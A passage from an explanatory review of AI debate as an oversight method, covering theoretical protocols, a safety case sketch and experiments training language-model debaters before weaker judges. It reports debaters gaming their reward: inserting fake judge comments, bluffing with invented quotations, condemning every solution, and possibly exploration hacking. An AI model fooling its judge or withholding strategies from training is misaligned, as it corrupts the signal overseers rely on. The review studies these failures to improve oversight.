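| Exact best response | Exact exploitability | Only in tiny debates. Revealing four of 100 pixels in turn allows about 94 million sequences, few enough to search |
| Local best response | A lower bound | Sample many possible statements each turn and choose the one that the judge model rates highest |
| Tablebase | Definite mistakes in part of the game | No close equivalent, since an answer key lists true answers, not winning arguments |
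| Trained adversary | A lower bound | Freeze one debater and train another to beat it |
| Cross-play | Improvement over past versions, and some cycles | Needs only saved versions and a judge |

Cross-play is the easiest of these to use, and researchers have already tried it with trained language models. But if newer versions stop beating older ones, the debaters may be near optimal play or may have stopped learning. A trained adversary is more informative because it can find weaknesses that no past version exploited. Using both would be sensible, as would testing the strongest arguments on people, since an adversary might win only by fooling the judge model.

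### Why nearly optimal need not mean nearly honest

Even a reliable measure of exploitability would leave open how often a debater lies. Suppose each lie lowers its chance of winning against the best possible opponent by δ, and it lies in a fraction f of its debates. If its exploitability is at most ε, then

f × δ ≤ ε, so f ≤ ε / δ

With an exploitability of 0.01, a debater can lie in at most 2% of debates if lying lowers its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The limit rises to 20% if lying lowers that chance by only 5 points, and there is no limit, even for an optimal debater, if lying doesn't lower it at all.

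How much a debater loses by lying depends on the judge, so Irving and colleagues expect behaviour near equilibrium to depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The weight the judge gives to exposing a flaw, compared with making a better argument, is particularly important. Stricter penalties for exposed lies would raise δ, but only for lies the opponent can expose, so the lies that survive training would tend to be the hardest to refute.

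*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth could still use their statements to disclose information they should keep private.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* considers tasks that a person could check by reading a long record of the work. In one version, one debater writes out all T steps of the task, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, which is little more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, and the honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

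Human judgements vary, so in another version Alice gives probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because it has a clear flaw. She estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

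This works only if small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K, the largest factor by which a change in the probabilities of human answers can be magnified in the final result. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task, though it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the published protocol would use about 20 million samples for a single disputed judgement, although proofs of this kind rarely try to minimize that number.

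The paper assumes developers train the debaters through self-play, starting from models that already predict human judgements very accurately. Alice must also write out her whole argument in a form people could check, which excludes much of what a model might know but can't explain.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with similar aims in which a single AI system proves its answers. Training only one learner would avoid the cycles that two learners can produce, but that learner would still have to find a good strategy.

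### Prover–estimator debate

If Alice doesn't have to write everything out, she can use obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to make this a losing strategy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
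2. Alice divides the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

When Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she gains an amount that depends on the size of the error. Each round compares Bob's earlier estimate with what his new estimates imply, and the last round compares his estimate with the human verdict.

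In the earlier argument of 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, Bob can now say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one. This is consistent with his belief that the conclusion is false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably choose a sound step, and she gains almost nothing because Bob's estimate for that step is off by only 0.001.

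But Bob can also use the same answer against a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its claims can't change the conclusion much. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. In a proof where all 1,000 steps must be right, ρ is 1,000. The protocol may therefore reject a correct proof, but instability doesn't help Alice win with a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims by computer and leaving less exact ones to debate. They corrected their main theorem in July 2026 after three of them found an error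 in how an earlier version defined stability.

The corrected theorem also offers a test of whether training has worked. If Alice knows the answers to all her claims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters divide a claim. If she often answers wrongly, a good Bob can hold her below that. Her average payoff is therefore informative, unlike a 50% win rate in symmetric self-play. But the test works only if Bob plays well, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn a high payoff.

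Training would also have to be very precise. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the reward for honesty is only 1/4,096, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Because the reward is so small, play that falls slightly short of equilibrium can hide many wrong answers. To guarantee that Alice is wrong less than 5% of the time, training would have to come within about 0.0000024 of equilibrium. This method still improves on having Bob challenge claims at random. If Alice made eight claims in each round, Bob would need about 33,000 random-challenge debates to catch a single hidden flaw, whereas about 1,000 debates with this method would provide a useful training signal.

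Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. In practice, this probably means giving Bob enough training to catch up after each change in Alice. They prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each round has few claims. But the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

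### The 2025 safety case sketch

Buhl and colleagues show where such a theorem would fit into a broader argument that a system is safe to use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends out a paper. The developer would have to show that training reached an equilibrium with few wrong answers, that the error rate stays low during use, and that a few errors can't cause a disaster. Debate training would continue while the agent works, to keep its behaviour from drifting.

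The claim about equilibrium has three parts. A proof would show that debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium. If further training brought little improvement, that would suggest the debaters had settled. The developer must then show that they have settled near an equilibrium of the whole game and aren't merely stuck. Buhl and colleagues call their evidence for this last part weak. Their evidence is that computers can quickly solve similar games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that.

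Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle would be exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Go programs also fail to explore useful moves, but not on purpose. The researchers call their suspicion mostly a hunch, since ordinary training could also get stuck.

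To look for unexplored strategies, developers could sample many arguments from a model they trust and see whether the best ones would get more reward than the debater's own. They could also train another model to predict how much reward the debater would gain from further exploration, or study the debater's internal workings. To check whether these tests work, they could build models that hold back and see whether the tests detect them.

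Training Bob further against a fixed Alice would also help, but Bob normally starts as a copy of the same model, so he might avoid the same arguments she does. An opponent trained separately from a different model would make the test more convincing.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism. In safety engineering, a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life, but the paper argues that alignment work has paid too little attention to this role and has concentrated on justifying systems after developers have built them. For debate, following the safety engineering approach would mean planning the tests for cycles and hidden weaknesses before training begins, and repeating them whenever the debaters or the judge change.

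## What happened when language models were trained to debate

Since 2023, several groups have trained language models to win debates before a judge that makes mistakes. Their experiments test whether such a judge can decide the winner, as the rules do in Go, while the debaters look for ways to win. The questions all had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a debater won by being right or by exploiting a weakness in the judge.

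### The first attempts

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge relied on the passages they quoted.

In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate through self-play. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers. Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement came from training the judge.

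Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were better. Their debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. At each turn they sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate from each, and trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the judge did not change.

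For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself more. When they replaced the judge with a different model, the debaters that had won most often still won most often (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

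Having an opponent seems to have discouraged judge hacking, but refutation contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved the model's prompts without changing the model itself. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality and emotional appeal. In each generation they dropped the prompts that lost most often and had a model write variations on the rest. Prompts selected for persuading the judge overfitted less than prompts selected for leading the judge to the truth, and did at least as well on new questions. In one run, however, the rational prompts led early on and the deceptive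 ones overtook them in the last two of 20 generations.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In all these experiments, the debaters argued for answers they had been assigned, and success meant a more accurate judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether debate training improves the debater's own answers, which matters more if the finished system will answer questions without a debate. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students.

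After Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises her solution, the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, so if six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The researchers trained a turn by keeping the earlier turns fixed, sampling several versions of that turn and comparing their rewards. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never changed and could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

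Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the correct one, much as the rules of Go score a finished game. Debate training used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
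| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob as critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Replacing the correct answers with a judge cost 4.67 percentage points, and adding Bob won back 2.11 of them:

share of the gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is much less certain than it looks because only one run used the correct answers, and the 95% interval for its peak extends down to 75.85%. If the true peak were that low, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the judge-only peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

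The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy declined as training continued, whereas with Bob it stayed near its highest level. A developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use. However, debate took more training steps to reach that peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems.

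### Judge hacking without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects.

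Suppose Alice solves 75 problems out of 100. At first the judge accepts 70 of her correct solutions and 10 of her wrong ones, so her average reward is 0.80 and the coefficient is 0.58. She then learns to sound more convincing without getting any better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises to 0.97, but the coefficient falls to 0.17.

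The judge-only runs followed this pattern. Alice's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell, and after the peak her accuracy fell too. She began adding fake comments to her solutions, written as if by the judge or by Bob, who was not taking part. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

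With Bob in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice hacked the judge faster than before. When she had to write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

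### Word limits and the balance between the players

The debates worked only after Kenton and colleagues put a word limit on Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. If Bob wins every debate, Alice gets no reward whether her solution is right or wrong, so training can't teach her to produce right ones.

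The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward when he went over. All three limits kept the game balanced. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but Alice stayed accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless rules like these restrict them. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

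Within the limits, Bob often conceded early in training that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his critiques correctly identified steps she had skipped. Others complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it did not say whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

Most runs began with an instruction for Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The instruction had no lasting effect, because confirming a correct solution earned him no reward, and he ended up with the same habits as a Bob told to attack. Training could also override a harmful instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first, once writing that she had forgotten she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same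 peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a harmful tendency a model has learned may be harder to remove than one that comes from a prompt.

### Bluffing before a weakened judge

To make the judge depend more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. With Bob as critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for longer, but the judge was easily swayed and Bob relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters. His valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes.

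A rebuttal by Alice partly made up for the judge's weakness. The verdicts became more reliable and were based more on the mathematics. But her rebuttals combined argument with bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no improvement because the verdicts were already reliable without it.

In another experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained only Bob, the critic, this time using the correct answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether Alice's solution was right, but he improved only slowly when his task was to bring the judge to the right verdict. So the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

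### Whether the debaters settled

Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to check whether the debaters had stopped improving. They matched saved versions of Alice and Bob against opponents saved at the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% of the run later.

Later versions of Alice did better against the same version of Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same version of Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and Alice's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, although they could have missed a cycle much shorter than 5% of training.

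The plateau is some evidence that the debaters were close to optimal play, but training a new Bob solely to defeat the final, frozen Alice would be a stronger test. Kenton and colleagues do not report doing this.

### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), in which a critic did exploit the judge. That experiment also used mathematics problems, but the debater was Qwen3-30B-A3B and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the game, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. In the other, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied a final time.

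The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on correct answers, as the researchers had hoped. These results come from a single run of each method. When Qwen3-30B-A3B also served as the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge was almost always right at the start.

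Meanwhile, in the longer game with the weak judge, the verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same strategies appeared with the stronger judge, but they took longer to develop.

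Accuracy could rise while the judge deteriorated because correct solutions still received more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average, so training still favours it. Accuracy stops rising only if the critic becomes so dominant that correct and wrong solutions receive the same average reward.

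Several differences could explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better. Their Bob could write at most 150 words, while the critic in the Wells experiment could write 768 tokens, or more than 500 words. Their judge was also a more capable model. Kenton and colleagues point to the problems used in the Wells experiment, which the Qwen debater could mostly solve before training began. Wells and colleagues had restricted how long the debater could reason, to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, so it has more to gain from inventing them.

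Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes will make the game robust or whether the critic will find a new trick after each fix.

### Whether the critic needs training

Self-play trains both sides. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues instead kept critics frozen while Alice trained. The results were similar to having no critic, or worse. Games that allowed draws did no better.

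Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came to a different conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several responses and keeps the one that scores highest, to imitate training for both sides of the debate. Earlier work had applied this method to one side at a time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, picked the most persuasive of several arguments while a dummy argument stood in for the opponent's.

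1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker model judges how likely each solution is to be correct after reading each critique.
3. The critic uses the most damaging of m critiques drawn at random.
4. The proposer uses the best of n solutions drawn at random, given how the critic will respond.

Raising n or m imitates more training for one side. If the solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's scores, the chance of using the one ranked k is

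(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10.

The tests covered 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Adding a critic reversed the decline, but choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on average. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, and optimising the rebuttal also added little.

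Results varied across the ten programming problems. Optimising the critic helped on five of them, mostly because a stronger critic could compute an input on which the program failed. In the smallest interesting case of one problem, about a random walk, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves until it has visited both ends. The proposed formula gave an average of 6 moves. A weak critique also gave 6 and did not identify the error, and the judge put the chance that the solution was right at 59%. With a strong critique, which gave 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

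The true average is 5, since the first move always reaches one end and the walker then needs four more on average to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong average, and the judge believed it completely. Selecting for such critiques rewards confident calculations whether or not they are correct.

A follow-up analysis posted in the discussion of the experiment suggests another reason for the small effect. Averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a great deal, but picking the harshest critique helped little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

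Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *RLAC* that critics trained alongside the model they criticise work better than fixed ones. The critic predicts where a response will fail, for example by naming one test that a program will not pass, and an external validator, rather than a judge, checks the prediction. The critic gets no reward for claiming a fault that isn't there, so training encourages it to find real ones.

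These results conflict less than they seem to. In Arcadia Alignment's method, the proposer can only choose among 50 answers that an untrained model would give. This best-of-n selection also works on one problem at a time, so the proposer can't learn a trick that works on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits and says that its method could not have detected a small benefit from optimising the critic. In a full training run, Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as she learned what a fixed judge overlooks.

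### When a judge benefits from a critic

A critic can help only if the judge uses the criticism well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested this without training the models. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with a proposer that defended its answer alone. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

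| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these differences or general ability explain the benefit, since the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The third result fell to 7.3 points with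 a simpler prompt.

Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

The two conditions fit the training experiments fairly well. Kenton and colleagues' model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, and their normal judge worked through Alice's solution and Bob's critique step by step. When they stopped the judge from reasoning, it could check little, and Bob's bluffs succeeded. Forceful language also swayed the small Llama judge in the Wells experiment.

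Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues found a benefit from rebuttals. Training may explain why Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from them. In that study, Bob had learned to invent quotations, which Alice could expose, while an untrained critic gives the proposer much less to expose. Elasky and colleagues also note that speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training, but they did not test this.

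### How the training curves differ from those of Go

Kenton and colleagues' debaters stopped improving less than halfway through their training, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks and volunteers are still training KataGo.

Alice's accuracy also levelled off by about 40% of the run when the researchers rewarded her for correct answers, so the judge can't be the only reason it stopped rising. The model, the set of problems or the training method must also have limited it. The judge's mistakes can account for only the last 2.6 percentage points between debate and training on correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate fails to close this gap.

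The judge-only runs have no counterpart in Go, where training to win is the same as training to play well. Alice's reward rose while her accuracy fell, so someone who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Tricks that fool a judge on one problem also carry over easily to others. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice on correct answers, she did much better on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained her with a judge, the gap in reward was much smaller. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. When they used only a fifth of the problems, Alice's reward from the judge rose faster in training, but her accuracy on new problems was worse. The ring attack on KataGo similarly worked game after game, even though the program played well otherwise.

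Irving and colleagues expected self-play to keep the opponents well matched. But Alice and Bob have different tasks, unlike the two sides in Go, and even though they shared a network, Bob dominated the game until the researchers limited his words.

Debate needs far fewer games than Go did. A 100-step run in the Wells experiment involves about 51,000 debates, roughly 1% of the number of games the smaller AlphaGo Zero played. The researchers estimate that the run costs $250. Human verdicts on those debates, at the price Liu and colleagues paid, would have cost about $230,000.

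### Problems with an answer key

Mathematics is a favourable subject for a judge because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the judge's beliefs or values. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions. Their task was harder than it had to be in one way, though, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Flawed reasoning can still reach a correct answer, so a judge that found a flaw might still have to solve the problem itself.

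The answer key also helped them design the game. Without it, they could have noticed that Bob won almost every debate, but they couldn't have measured the judge's decline or confirmed that the word limits had prevented it. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues envision a future in which people write the rules, check samples of the results and revise the game, rather than judge most debates directly. People would have to do this on questions where checking is difficult.

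Even problems with definite answers can have wrong answer keys. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong. The researchers dropped three problem sets for this reason, including BigCodeBench, where the debates had revealed tests that did not match the instructions.

None of these experiments trained debaters on questions that people dispute. The closest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who had models that were not trained to debate argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological claims. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without any planted beliefs, its accuracy fell from 85.3% before reading the debates to 78.9% afterwards, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.
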